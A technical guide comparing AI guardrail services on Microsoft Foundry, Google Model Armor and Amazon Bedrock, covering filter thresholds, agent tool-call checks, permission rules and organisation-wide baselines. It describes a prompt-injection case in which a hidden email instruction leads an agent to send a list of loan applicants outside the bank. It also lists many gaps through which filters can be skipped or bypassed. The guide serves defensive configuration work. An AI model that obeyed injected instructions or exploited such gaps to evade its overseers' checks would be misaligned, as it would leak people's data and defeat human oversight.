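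When the platform blocks a prompt, the application gets an HTTP 400 error, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. When it blocks a response, the application gets a result whose finish reason is "content_filter", usually with no text. If the application shows the response as the model writes it, the user may have read the beginning before the filter blocks the rest. Developers have to write the message that users see in each case.

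These codes also help distinguish a filter's block from a model's refusal. When a model refuses a request, it returns an ordinary response with an ordinary finish reason.

When a guardrail annotates content without blocking it, the application makes the final decision. The guide for the insurance company lists anatomical terms and accident descriptions in claims as causes of false positives. With annotations alone, the insurer could accept content rated medium severity for violence in an injury claim and send content with the same rating to a human reviewer elsewhere. The guide predicts that raising the thresholds would cut false positives by 70% to 80%, but it includes no measurements.

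Only approved customers may annotate content in the harm categories without blocking it. Other customers can get part of the same information because Foundry also annotates content below the blocking threshold. A customer who blocks only high-severity content can therefore count the low- and medium-severity messages that a stricter setting would have blocked. Those messages still reach the model, so this method suits a test system better than a public one.

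### Who can turn the filters off

All customers can choose the Low, Medium or High threshold. To turn a harm filter partly or fully off, they must apply through the "Limited Access Review: Modified Guardrails" form. Microsoft considers applications only from customers and partners that a Microsoft account team manages or that belong to an eligible programme, and these applicants must also meet further requirements. Azure Government customers use a separate form.

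The rule also restricts who can apply. *Configure content filters* says that customers could not, at the time, become managed customers. A small insurer without an account team might have as good a reason as a large one to turn off the violence filter, but under those terms it could only set the threshold to high severity and accept the remaining false positives.

The portal enforces the rule by preventing ordinary customers from deleting the input and output controls for the four harm categories. These customers can only override a control by adding another for the same risk with different settings and confirming the replacement.

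Approval to change guardrails is separate from approval to change abuse monitoring, which Microsoft uses to detect violations of its terms. A customer with permission to turn off a filter may therefore still be monitored. Microsoft may apply stricter criteria for turning off monitoring on some advanced models.

### Model Armor templates

A Model Armor guardrail is a template, a set of filters and thresholds that an application names when it requests a check. Before creating one, the customer must enable the service and get permission to manage templates. According to Google Cloud's *Create and manage templates*, the customer then picks a region, which they can't change later, chooses whether to check text, images or both, and sets the filters. The template can also include custom error codes and messages for blocked prompts and responses.

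| Filter | What it looks for | Main setting |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content, dangerous content | A confidence level for each category |
| Child sexual abuse material | References to such material | None; always on |
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | Attempts to override instructions or safety rules | On or off, with a confidence level |
| Sensitive data | Card numbers, credentials and other data types | Basic or advanced mode |
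| Malicious URLs | Links to phishing sites or malware | On or off |

Google Cloud applies the child-abuse filter by default, and customers can't turn it off. Microsoft puts child-abuse material in its sexual content category at high severity, so every threshold flags it.

The platforms' other categories don't match either. Model Armor has no category named violence or self-harm, although some of that content may count as harassment or dangerous content. A company moving from Foundry would have to test how the grieving user's message is handled, because Model Armor has no equivalent setting.

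The template also fixes the version of most filters, so a customer can stay on one version while testing the next. Bedrock updates its detectors automatically, whereas Model Armor customers have some control over when they update, at least until Google Cloud retires their version.

As on Bedrock, an update through the API can change more than the developer intended. The developer lists the fields to change, and if the list is empty, the update applies to the entire filter configuration.

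### Confidence levels

Model Armor's levels measure how likely content is to violate a category, not how serious the violation would be, so "High" is the most lenient level and "Low and above" is the strictest. Setting the level to "None" turns the category off.

When set to High, Model Armor could therefore flag a mild but unmistakable insult and miss a veiled threat, as Bedrock does at Low strength. Foundry's default threshold might instead allow the insult as low severity and block the threat, if the classifier recognizes it.

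For hate speech, harassment and similar content, Google Cloud suggests starting at High and advises against Low and above because of the risk of blocking harmless messages. Its advice on prompt injection is less consistent:

- The table of confidence levels says Low and above may suit prompt injection, where a missed attack can be critical.
- The best practices on the same page recommend starting at High or at Medium and above.
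- The sample configuration uses Medium, or High for Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for businesses.
- *Create and manage templates* recommends High, to minimise false positives and keep detection consistent.

A customer could cite Google Cloud in support of any of the three levels, so the harm a successful attack could do is a better guide. An assistant that can read account records may justify more false alarms than one that only answers questions about opening hours, because a missed attack could do more damage. In either case, Google Cloud advises testing on known good and bad examples and giving users a way to report wrongly blocked messages.

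### Basic and advanced sensitive data modes

Model Armor uses another Google service, Sensitive Data Protection, to find personal and confidential data. The basic mode detects six types: credit card numbers, financial account numbers, US social security numbers, US individual taxpayer numbers, Google Cloud credentials and Google Cloud API keys. It does not look for names, email addresses or phone numbers, and it cannot remove the data it finds.

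In advanced mode, the customer supplies an inspection template that lists the types of data to look for, including custom types. A second, optional template describes how to transform any matches, for example by redacting them or replacing them with tokens. A hotel that wanted to hide guests' names and booking numbers would need advanced mode with both templates. With the inspection template alone, Model Armor would detect the data but leave it in the text.

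Blocking a prompt instead of redacting it can also interrupt the conversation. In Google Cloud's example, a customer types a credit card number into a support chat, and Model Armor's verdict blocks the whole prompt. The customer has to start again and may see a warning not to share financial details. Redacting the number could let the rest of the question reach the model.

Because the templates are part of Sensitive Data Protection, a customer can use the same definitions in Model Armor and elsewhere. This saves work, but a change to a shared template can affect every application that relies on it. If the template is in another project, the customer has to give Model Armor permission to read and use it.

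### Separate templates for input and output

Google Cloud recommends one template for prompts and another for responses, because the risks differ. For the bank's assistant, the input template might screen for jailbreaks and account numbers that users paste in by mistake, and the output template for harmful content, leaked data and malicious links.

With separate templates for prompts and responses, the bank can see which check caused a block and adjust that check alone. If users complain that the assistant rejects ordinary questions, the developers can relax the prompt injection filter without weakening the check on responses. Bedrock and Foundry offer the same separation within one guardrail. With Model Armor, the application has to name the right template for each check, so a test should confirm that the developers haven't swapped them.

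### Inspect only, or inspect and block

A template's enforcement type determines what happens after Model Armor finds a violation. With "Inspect only", Model Armor records the finding in Cloud Logging, Google Cloud's log storage service, and the prompt or response continues. With "Inspect and block", it also returns a verdict to block. If the developer sets neither, a beta version of Google Cloud's software library treats the template as "Inspect and block".

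Google Cloud recommends starting with "Inspect only" and using the log to adjust the thresholds before switching to blocking. Unlike Foundry, Model Armor requires no approval to use an inspect-only mode.

Google Cloud says that "Inspect only" gives no useful information unless the customer has turned on Cloud Logging. Without it, the filters still run, but they block nothing and leave no record. The bank could test for a week and learn nothing, and it might mistake the empty log for evidence that no violations occurred.

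Model Armor normally processes content in memory and discards it after the check. Turning on logging creates a privacy risk because, depending on the settings, the log can contain parts of the prompts and responses, including the sensitive data that the filter was meant to catch. The customer has to decide who may read these records and how long to keep them.

With "Inspect and block", the caller still has to carry out the verdict. If the bank's code ignores a verdict on a jailbreak, the model receives the prompt. Someone who looked only at the template and the log would believe that the defence had worked, because the template is set to "Inspect and block" and the log records a violation. When a Google Cloud service calls Model Armor through a built-in connection, that service has to carry out the verdict instead of the bank's code. In both cases, a proper test has to check whether the prompt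 reached the model.

### The two designs compared

| | Microsoft Foundry | Google Model Armor |
|---|---|---|
| Before the customer configures anything | Microsoft.DefaultV2 applies to the model | The customer has to enable the service and create a template |
| What thresholds measure | Severity | Confidence |
| Strictest setting, by its stated behaviour | Low | Low and above |
| Prompt attacks | Yes or no | Confidence levels |
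| Reporting without blocking | Requires approval for the harm categories | Open to any customer, but needs Cloud Logging |
| Turning filters off | Requires approval for the harm categories | Allowed, except for the child-abuse filter |
| Who blocks | The platform | The service or application that called Model Armor |

An organisation can restrict these choices further with rules that apply to all its projects, such as the minimum requirements that Google Cloud calls floor settings.

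Companies that use several clouds risk misconfiguring their filters because the services use the same setting names differently. High is the strictest filter strength on Bedrock but the most lenient active level on Model Armor. Microsoft describes High on Foundry as flagging only the most severe content, but "High blocking" in the portal appears to mean the opposite. A bank whose security policy said "set all filters to High" could therefore have the strictest filtering on Bedrock, the most lenient on Model Armor and either on Foundry, depending on which Foundry scale its staff used.

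## Guardrails on agents' tool calls

An agent can do harm between the user's request and its final answer, in steps that input and output filters don't check. Suppose an employee in the bank's loan department asks an agent to go through the morning's email and answer anything routine. One email contains a hidden instruction to send a list of loan applicants to an outside address. The agent reads the email with one tool, sends the list with another and reports that it has answered four messages. The request and the report are both harmless, so a guardrail that checks only those two texts will not detect the leak.

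To catch the attack, the guardrail would have to check the email when the tool returns it, or the outgoing message before the agent sends it. Checking the outgoing message is the last chance to prevent the harm, because the bank can't take back an email that has left its systems.

### Tool checks in Foundry

Microsoft Foundry offers both checks. *Foundry Control Plane* (2025) announced them as a public preview in November 2025. They were still in preview in June 2026, as were agent guardrails as a whole.

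The tool call check covers the tool the agent proposes to use and the data it would send. If a filter finds a violation, Foundry doesn't run the call, and the agent stops until the user writes again. The tool response check covers everything the tool returns, before it enters the agent's memory. If a filter finds an injected instruction, the agent stops immediately and doesn't save the text, which could otherwise influence later steps.

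Because a violation stops the agent, a false positive can interrupt a long task. A harmless email that says "ignore my earlier instructions and use the new account" might stop the loan department's agent halfway through the inbox. The bank also cannot try the filters in a report-only mode first, because Microsoft supports only "Annotate and block" for agents.

The tool checks work only under certain conditions:

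- The agent has to be one that the customer developed in the Foundry Agent Service. Foundry's guardrails don't apply to other agents that the customer has merely registered in its control plane.
- The tool has to support the checks. An April 2026 copy of Microsoft's page on intervention points lists eight that do: Azure AI Search, Azure Functions, OpenAPI, SharePoint, Fabric data agents, two Bing search tools and browser automation.
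- The risk has to be one that Foundry can check for in agents. Groundedness and spotlighting were not supported for agents in June 2026, though both worked on models.

If any of these conditions isn't met, a control can appear in the guardrail but do nothing. The list of tools doesn't include the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so the checks may not cover a bank's email system connected this way. A developer can test whether they do by having the email tool return a planted instruction. When a control blocks something in Foundry's playground, a message shows the risk detected and the intervention point.

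For agents built elsewhere, Microsoft has published an open specification with five checkpoints, including one at tool execution, which other agent frameworks can adopt.

### Task adherence and spotlighting

Task adherence checks whether an agent's planned action fits the task. If the employee asked the agent to reply to routine messages and it proposes to delete the mailbox, the action is wrong even though the tool call contains no offensive text. According to Microsoft, Foundry's guided setup, in which the developer answers questions about the agent, adds this control when the agent can take consequential actions such as sending email or changing records.

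The check is only as precise as the task. A request to "deal with my inbox" could justify almost any reply, and an attacker can make a harmful action look like part of the job. If an outsider asks for a copy of the July loan summary, sending it may seem to be what the employee wanted.

Spotlighting marks text from outside sources, for example with special formatting or a different encoding, so that the model can distinguish it from the user's and developer's instructions. It relies on the model to give the marked text less weight and, unlike a detector, doesn't decide whether the text contains an attack.

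Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether agents can use spotlighting. The guided setup enables it when the developer says the agent calls external tools, but the June overview lists it as unsupported for agents and gives this as a reason a guardrail may seem not to work. The overview lists the check for indirect attacks as supported for agents, so that check is the safer control to rely on.

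In the guided setup, the developer also specifies who will use the agent, and the controls are lighter for internal teams. The loan department's agent has only internal users, but its most dangerous input comes from strangers' emails, so the developer has to declare those outside sources when answering the later question about inputs.

### When an agent's guardrail replaces its model's

In Foundry, an agent's own guardrail fully replaces its model's guardrail. In Microsoft's example, the model's guardrail checks for violence at the High setting, while the agent's guardrail checks at Low and doesn't check tool traffic for violence.

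| Stage | Model's guardrail | Agent's guardrail | What Foundry does |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | High | Low | Checks at Low |
| Tool call | Not available | None | Doesn't check |
| Tool response | Not available | None | Doesn't check |
| Final answer | High | Low | Checks at Low |

The High setting on the model has no effect on this agent. Microsoft's descriptions of the severity levels contradict each other, so Low could make the agent either stricter or more lenient. In either case, violent content can pass between the agent and its tools unchecked.

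A control can also disappear completely. Suppose the bank's security team adds a personal data filter to the model's guardrail, and a developer later gives the agent a guardrail without one. The agent can then put customers' account numbers in its answers without any check. The filter still appears in the model's settings, so someone reviewing only the model would miss the problem.

An agent with no guardrail of its own inherits the model's, which may not be Microsoft's default. According to Microsoft's instructions for removing a guardrail, however, deselecting an agent from a guardrail assigns the agent the Microsoft default. A developer who removes a guardrail should therefore check which one has replaced it.

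The rules are different again for hosted agents, which customers supply as their own software containers. Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent* describes a block of settings called rai_config. The default guardrail applies if the developer includes the block without naming a guardrail, but the agent runs with no guardrail if the developer leaves the block out.

### Model Armor on agent traffic

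Google Cloud checks agents' traffic as it crosses the network. Its Agent Gateway carries messages between users, agents and outside systems, and passes their content to Model Armor. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway*, Model Armor can check the user's request to the agent, the agent's answer, the agent's request to an outside system and that system's reply. The customer can use a different template for each. If Model Armor blocks an outgoing request, the gateway ends the connection before the request reaches the tool.

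Model Armor can also remove sensitive data without blocking the message. According to Google Cloud, if blocking is turned on and a redaction template is set up, it redacts the sensitive data when that is the only violation it finds. If another filter also finds a violation, it blocks the whole message. The loan agent's email could therefore go out with an account number removed, but not if it also contained a phishing link.

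Coverage depends on how the customer built the agent and how it connects to its tools. The gateway's checks cover traffic between users and agents only if the agents run on Google's platform and use its Agent Development Kit. They cover traffic between agents and outside systems if it uses MCP, A2A (a protocol for communication between agents), or services that follow OpenAI's format. For MCP, Model Armor checks tool calls and their results, the prompts that an agent fetches from a server, and the errors that tools return, since the author of a malicious tool could hide an instruction in an error message. It does not check other MCP traffic, including the list of available tools and the resources that a server offers.

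Gemini Enterprise has a separate connection to Model Armor with a different scope. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise* states that this connection covers agents employees make in the app, but not the organisation's custom agents.

Customers can also have Model Armor check calls to Google's own MCP servers. Google Cloud has promoted this as automatically scanning "all MCP traffic in the project", but according to its documentation, the scanning excludes servers that don't support Model Armor, as well as the same unchecked MCP traffic. Google Cloud suggests testing the connection by putting a test phishing link in a tool call and confirming that the call fails.

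### Checking content and checking permission

The filters described so far mostly check content. Suppose someone outside the bank emails the loan department to ask for the July summary, and the agent drafts a reply that includes it. A content filter would pass the reply because it contains no threats, card numbers or injected instructions, even though the recipient shouldn't have the summary. A permission rule that allows the agent to email only the bank's own addresses would stop the message regardless of its content.

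| Email the agent tries to send | Content filter | Permission rule |
|---|---|---|
| Polite note to a colleague | Passes | Allows |
| July loan summary to an outsider | Passes | Stops |
| Customers' card numbers to a colleague | Blocks, if the detector finds them | Allows |
| Wrong interest rate to a colleague | Passes | Allows |

A content filter estimates whether a text belongs to a category, such as hate speech or personal data. It can flag a text wrongly or miss one it should flag, and even a correct classification doesn't establish whether the agent is allowed to send the text to a particular person. A permission rule determines definitively whether a tool call meets the written conditions. It can't establish that the message is true, that the employee wanted the agent to send it or that the conditions are the right ones. In the last row, the colleague gets the wrong interest rate even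 though both checks work correctly.

Google's tutorial *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* applies both permission and content checks to a mortgage agent with tools for documents, income verification and corporate email. The permission check uses the request's headers to determine whether the agent may contact a tool's server, and Model Armor checks the content. As configured in the tutorial, the permission check can block the agent's access to the email server, but it can't distinguish emails to colleagues from emails to outsiders once the agent has access. Making that distinction requires a rule that examines the recipient's address.

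Microsoft also controls agents' access separately from content. Foundry gives each agent an identity in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access, and organisations can base access policies on that identity.

### Tool rules in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AWS lets customers write rules about the details of a tool call, such as the recipient of an email. The rules are part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents, and became generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS calls these rules policies, but they serve a different purpose from the filters in a Bedrock guardrail, which it also calls policies.

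The agent reaches its tools through a gateway, which checks each call against a set of rules before the tool runs. The security company Trend Micro points out that without these rules, an agent that has logged in to the gateway can call any tool on it.

Customers write the rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for permissions, or describe them in English for AWS to translate. Each rule permits or forbids an action. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the gateway denies a call if no rule permits it, and a single matching "forbid" overrides every "permit". A rule's conditions can refer to the caller's identity and to the values in the agent's tool call.

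The bank could use the following rule, with invented names, to keep the agent's email inside the firm:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"EmailTool___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"bank-gateway"
) unless {
  context.input.recipient like "*@bank.example"
};
```

The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule blocks the call unless the recipient field ends in the bank's domain. The bank needs another rule to permit the email tool. Because the recipient rule is a "forbid", it will still apply if someone later adds a rule that permits everything.

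The rule could still let through an email to an outside address. If the tool accepts several addresses in one field, an attacker could list an outside address first and a colleague's second. The field would end in the right domain, so the gateway would allow the call. The rule also ignores any separate field for copies. Cedar doesn't support regular expressions, according to AWS's *Limitations*, so the simplest solution may be a tool that accepts one recipient per call and has no copy field.

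Small errors in a rule matter because the gateway applies it exactly. In AWS's example, only a user named John may process refunds, and only of $500 or less. But AWS's rule requires the amount to be less than 500, so the gateway would stop John from processing a refund of exactly $500. AWS uses automated reasoning to look for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. This check can't determine whether the bank meant to allow the $500 refund, so the bank should test values on both sides of each limit.

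The rules apply only to traffic that goes through the gateway. If the agent's own code connects directly to the mail server, the recipient rule doesn't run. According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the gateway also allows all MCP prompts and resources, which are text and data that a server offers to agents.

Customers can test a rule without enforcing it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a metric that counts the calls whose outcome the rule would have changed. LOG_ONLY can be set for a single rule or for the whole set, and the setting for the whole set takes precedence. If the whole set is in LOG_ONLY, the bank's recipient rule will block nothing, even if it is marked as active.

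### Content scores in tool rules

Since June 2026, AgentCore rules have also been able to use content checks (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). For example, a rule can forbid a call if a message's violence score is above 0.7. This lets the bank check the recipient and the content at the same gateway.

Jinno (2026) tested the feature for a consultancy in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*. With only a rule against violent content, the gateway would have blocked every request, because no rule permitted anything. So Jinno added a rule that permitted everything. This works for filtering violence, but a bank that copied it without a separate "forbid" rule for outside recipients would let the agent email anyone.

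In one of Jinno's tests, the gateway blocked the same Japanese threat in three of four attempts. Jinno suggests that the score varied around the threshold of 0.2. Four attempts are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they show that a content check can give different results for the same input even inside a permission rule, whereas the recipient rule would give the same result each time.

Jinno also tried a type of rule that checks an action's output after the action has finished and withholds any output that violates it. This could suit a tool that looks up customer records, since it can keep personal data out of the reply. It would be too late for an email tool, because the message would already have been sent.

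### Rules about earlier actions

An ordinary Cedar rule checks only the current call, so it can miss a mistake that shows up only across several calls. In an AWS example reposted in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), an agent looks up a customer, makes up a different account number and transfers money to the wrong account. Both calls are allowed when checked separately.

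AWS offers temporal policies for such cases, which are rules that depend on what the agent has already done in the same session. They are written in Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of permitting a sale of shares only if someone approved the same stock and number of shares within the past hour. A similar rule could require a transfer to use the account number that the lookup returned. The bank could also replace its ban on outside email with a rule that allows a message once a supervisor has approved the recipient.

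The application that calls the gateway supplies the session's identifier, and each new session starts with an empty history. A limit of ten emails per session therefore won't stop an agent from sending more if it can start another session. The order of calls also matters, because if the agent asks for approval and tries to send the email at the same time, the gateway may not yet have a record of the approval when it checks the email.

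Temporal rules are also harder to review. AWS's tools for formally analysing Cedar rules don't support temporal conditions, InfoQ (2026) reports, so a bank that uses such conditions has to rely more on its own tests to find loopholes.

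## Making a guardrail compulsory across an organisation

A guardrail protects only the applications that use it. Suppose the bank has 40 teams building on generative AI, and its security staff have written a good guardrail. One team uses it as written, another copies it and relaxes the violence filter, and a third leaves it out to meet a deadline. The third team's application is protected only by the model's own refusals and any safeguards the platform provides by default. To prevent this, the bank needs a baseline (minimum guardrail settings that all its projects must meet) and a way to enforce it.

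Amazon Bedrock can reject model calls that don't specify the required guardrail, or it can automatically apply the guardrail to every call. Microsoft Foundry compares the settings of deployed models with a policy and reports the models that don't comply. Google Cloud sets minimum requirements for Model Armor templates and can also screen calls to its Gemini models.

### Access conditions on Bedrock

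AWS's older method works through Identity and Access Management (IAM), the system that determines what each person or program may do in AWS. In March 2025, AWS introduced a condition called bedrock:GuardrailIdentifier (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI*, 2025). An administrator adds the condition to the permission that lets a role call models, and specifies the guardrail the role must use. Bedrock rejects any call that names a different guardrail. The condition applies to Bedrock's Invoke and Converse calls.

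The condition restricts only the roles that have it. The sample permissions in AWS's *Set up permissions to use Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* let a role call any foundation model in a region and apply a guardrail, but don't require the guardrail on each call. A developer who copies the sample can therefore call a model without one. IAM also combines a role's permissions, so a role with both the sample permission and the restricted one can still make unguarded calls. The bank can prevent this with a rule that explicitly denies calls without the guardrail, because in IAM a denial overrides any permission.

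The administrator must also choose which version of the guardrail to require. Classmethod, a Japanese technology company, tried the condition in March 2025 with a permission that accepted either version 1 or the working draft. Accepting the draft is convenient for testing, but in production anyone able to edit it could weaken the guardrail without changing the permission.

Even a correct condition checks only which guardrail the call specifies, so a developer can specify the required guardrail and still use input tags to exclude part of the prompt from that guardrail's checks.

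### Enforcement across accounts

Large AWS customers usually have many accounts, often one or more per team, and group them into an organisation run from a management account. Since April 2026, the management account has been able to impose a guardrail on the other accounts' Bedrock calls, whether or not the developers ask for one. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) lists the feature as available in all commercial and US government regions that support Bedrock Guardrails. An account's administrators can also impose a guardrail on that account alone.

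AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), written while the feature was in preview, describes the setup for an organisation:

1. The administrator creates the guardrail in the management account and saves a numbered version, which the other accounts can't change.
2. The administrator gives the other accounts access to the guardrail, and the roles in those accounts also need permission to apply it.
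3. The administrator writes a Bedrock policy that names the guardrail and its version, and attaches the policy to the whole organisation, a group of accounts or a single account.

If the organisation, the account and the application each specify a guardrail, Bedrock applies all three. Where they set the same filter differently, Bedrock uses the strictest setting. High is the strictest filter strength. The table applies this rule to invented settings for the loan department.

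| Filter | Organisation | Account | Application | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Medium | High | Low | High |
| Card numbers | Block | Not set | Not set | Block |
| Topic "Investment Advice" | Not set | Not set | Block | Block |

The developer's Low setting for hate has no effect, but the topic the developer added still applies. A team can therefore add protections to the baseline but can't remove any. AWS charges for each enforced guardrail. The extra checks also count towards the usage limits of the account that makes the call, so a busy application could reach its limit after head office adds a guardrail.

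Enforced guardrails can't include Automated Reasoning checks. During the preview, AWS warned that including them would cause calls to fail.

### Tags, models and mistakes in the policy

Whoever writes the policy decides whether developers may use tags to limit what the enforced guardrail checks. The "Comprehensive" setting ignores the tags, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* recommends it for organisations that don't want to rely on developers to tag the right text. The "Selective" setting follows the tags and reduces processing.

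According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies*, Comprehensive is the default for both system prompts and conversation messages. Under Selective, if there are no tags, the guardrail checks all of the messages but none of the system prompt. AWS's sample policy sets system prompts to Selective, so an administrator who copied it would leave them unchecked unless developers tagged them. The sample from the preview had a similar problem because it was set to honour input tags, even though AWS explained beside it that ignoring them prevents developers from bypassing the guardrail.

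The baseline applies to all models unless the policy lists exceptions, and a model on both the inclusion and exclusion lists is exempt. Embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning, need to be excluded because they don't support guardrails. AWS said during the preview that calling one under an enforced guardrail would produce an error, so the bank's document search could stop working if its policy included every model. AWS's sample policy excludes two embedding models.

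AWS warns that an incorrect guardrail identifier in the policy, such as a mistyped one, will make all Bedrock calls across the target organisation fail. This is safer than letting calls through unchecked, but it could take down all 40 teams' applications at once. AWS advises attaching the policy to a few accounts first and watching for alerts about invalid policies. Bedrock prevents anyone from deleting a guardrail while an enforcement setting is using it.

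### Calls the Bedrock baseline may miss

A policy names a separate guardrail for each AWS region. If the bank covers only Virginia and a developer calls a model in Oregon, the organisation's guardrail won't apply. The bank would have to create a guardrail in Oregon or stop its developers from using Bedrock there. When it strengthens the baseline, it has to save a new version and update the policy for every region.

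It is less clear what happens on bedrock-mantle, one of Bedrock's two endpoints (the web addresses to which applications send model calls). According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, the recommended endpoint, bedrock-runtime, supports guardrails, but bedrock-mantle doesn't. Developers may choose bedrock-mantle for its built-in web search, long-running tasks and some models that aren't available on bedrock-runtime.

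AWS describes enforcement as covering every model call in Bedrock, but its endpoint guide doesn't explain how an enforced guardrail affects calls to bedrock-mantle. Bedrock might refuse them or let them through unchecked. The bank can find out by sending both endpoints a prompt that the baseline should block. The access condition also has a gap, because AWS's 2025 announcement covers only Invoke and Converse calls, which bedrock-mantle doesn't accept. The bank would be safer denying its developers access to bedrock-mantle until it has tested the endpoint.

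Enforcement also can't reach models outside Bedrock, where the filters run only if the team's own code calls ApplyGuardrail.

### Microsoft's guardrail policies

In Foundry, a guardrail policy sets minimum controls for model deployments, the configured copies of models that applications call. The policy covers either an Azure subscription, which is a unit of billing and administration, or a resource group within one. Only people with the Owner or Resource Policy Contributor role at one of those levels can create or edit policies. Anyone with access to a project can see whether its deployments comply.

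The policy's author chooses the controls, sets the scope and can add exceptions. A policy for a whole subscription can exempt resource groups or individual deployments. Microsoft suggests exceptions for test environments and for older deployments that can't meet new requirements. The bank could exempt one experimental model without relaxing the baseline for the applications around it. It would have to remember to remove the exception if customers began using the model.

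A new policy can take up to 30 minutes to appear in the Foundry portal, and an edited one can take as long to come into force. Azure Policy, Microsoft's general service for checking cloud resources against rules, then scans the deployments. How long the scan takes depends on how many resources the policy covers. When it finishes, the portal marks non-compliant deployments "Violations detected", and a "Fix now" button opens the guardrail settings for correction.

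Microsoft describes a process in which these policies report non-compliant deployments and someone then fixes them, although it uses the words "mandate" and "enforcement". Azure Policy can block a resource that breaks a rule, but Microsoft's instructions for guardrail policies don't mention blocking. Unless its own tests show otherwise, the bank should assume that a non-compliant deployment will run until someone fixes it. If a developer deploys a model with weak filters on Friday evening and nobody reads the compliance page until Monday, customers could use it all weekend.

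A call to a compliant deployment may still not meet the baseline, because an agent's guardrail replaces the one on its model, and a developer can select a different guardrail in a request header. Microsoft describes the policies as setting requirements for deployments, so the bank would have to review its agents and application code separately.

Foundry has a tab that compares guardrail settings across a subscription, including deployments that no policy covers. The bank could use it to find disabled filters before deciding on its baseline.

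### Google's floor settings

Google Cloud refers to its baseline as "floor settings". An administrator can define them at any level of a customer's resource hierarchy, which runs from the organisation down through folders to projects.

When settings at different levels conflict, those at the lower level completely replace those at the higher level, according to the July 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Model Armor floor settings*. In Google Cloud's example, a folder requires the malicious URL filter, and a project inside it requires only prompt injection detection at medium confidence. Templates in the project must meet the project's requirement but don't need the URL filter.

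A project can inherit the floor above it, define its own or disable floor settings. The table applies the 2025 rule to an invented bank. The organisation-level floor requires the malicious URL filter and prompt injection detection at "Medium and above". The retail banking folder has its own floor, which requires only prompt injection detection, at "Low and above", the strictest level.

| Project | Its own choice | What its templates must include |
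|---|---|---|
| Treasury, outside the folder | Inherit | URL filter, and prompt injection at Medium and above |
| Mortgages, in the folder | Inherit | Prompt injection at Low and above |
| Loans, in the folder | Custom: prompt injection at High | Prompt injection at High |
| Marketing, in the folder | Disable | Nothing |

The folder's administrator may have meant to strengthen the baseline, and did so for prompt injection, but accidentally removed the URL filter from Mortgages. Loans has moved to the most lenient level, and Marketing has no floor. Under Bedrock's rule, which applies the strictest setting, all four projects would keep both of the organisation's requirements.

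The 2025 rule fits poorly with Google Cloud's stated aim of using floor settings to stop developers from lowering security below an acceptable level. Floor settings can do this only if developers lack permission to change the floor on their own projects. Google Cloud's overview from October 2026 still calls floor settings a baseline but doesn't state which level prevails when floors conflict. An organisation that relies on them should therefore test the current rule by giving a trial project a weaker floor than its folder.

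### What the floor applies to

Floor settings can apply to templates, to calls to Gemini models on the Vertex AI platform, or to both. With the template option, Google Cloud checks every new or modified template against the floor, but existing templates can remain below it. Customers with the Premium or Enterprise tier of Security Command Center, Google Cloud's security monitoring service, get a high-severity finding for each such template, showing the required and actual levels. Other customers would have to look for these templates themselves.

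A strict template has no effect if the application never calls Model Armor. The Vertex AI option is closer to Bedrock's enforcement because it screens Gemini requests and responses directly against the floor. But if the administrator set it to "Inspect only", it would screen every Gemini call in the project without blocking any.

The 2025 instructions for disabling a floor also contain mistakes. The command-line example only displays the current settings, and the web request example sets enforcement to "true". An administrator who followed either could believe the floor was off when it was still on, though checking the setting afterwards would reveal the error.

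### The baselines compared

| | Bedrock access condition | Bedrock enforcement | Foundry policy | Model Armor floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a project weaken the baseline? | It can use tags to narrow the check | No, unless the policy respects tags | Yes, but a scan should report a deployment that falls short | Yes, under the 2025 rule, if it can change its own floor |
| Are calls without a guardrail refused? | Yes, for roles with the condition | No, Bedrock adds the guardrail | Microsoft describes no refusal | No, but the floor can screen Gemini calls |
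| What does it cover? | Invoke and Converse calls | All models by default, in the regions named; bedrock-mantle is unclear | Model deployments in a subscription or resource group | New and changed templates, Gemini on Vertex AI, or both |
| Who can grant exceptions? | Whoever manages IAM permissions | The management account or an administrator it appoints | An Owner or Resource Policy Contributor | Whoever can change a lower-level floor |

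Bedrock's enforcement gives the central security team the most control, but it also makes a badly chosen baseline harder to work around. Suppose the bank blocks violent content everywhere at High strength, but its fraud team needs a model to summarise threatening letters sent to customers. The team can't loosen the filter in its own application. The bank would have to exempt a model for every application under the policy, or move the fraud team to a separate account with a lighter policy. In Foundry, the policy's author could exempt only the fraud team's deployment. On Google Cloud, under the 2025 rule, the team could lower the floor for its own project, possibly without the security department's agreement.

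## What the filters do not inspect, and what happens when they fail

An organisation-wide baseline determines where a guardrail runs, but the detectors can handle only certain text lengths, languages and file types. When content falls outside these limits, the service may return an error, skip the check or check the content less accurately. An error is the easiest to notice, because a message that was skipped or checked less accurately can look like one that passed.

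### Long texts

Google Cloud counts text in tokens of about four characters each. In November 2026, Google Cloud listed these limits for Model Armor:

| What Model Armor checks | Limit | Beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks, harmful content and child-abuse material | 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters | The filter reports a violation if it finds one, and otherwise reports a skipped check |
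| Sensitive data | 0.5 MB, or about 130,000 tokens of English | Same |
| Malicious links | The first 256 links | Model Armor doesn't scan the rest |
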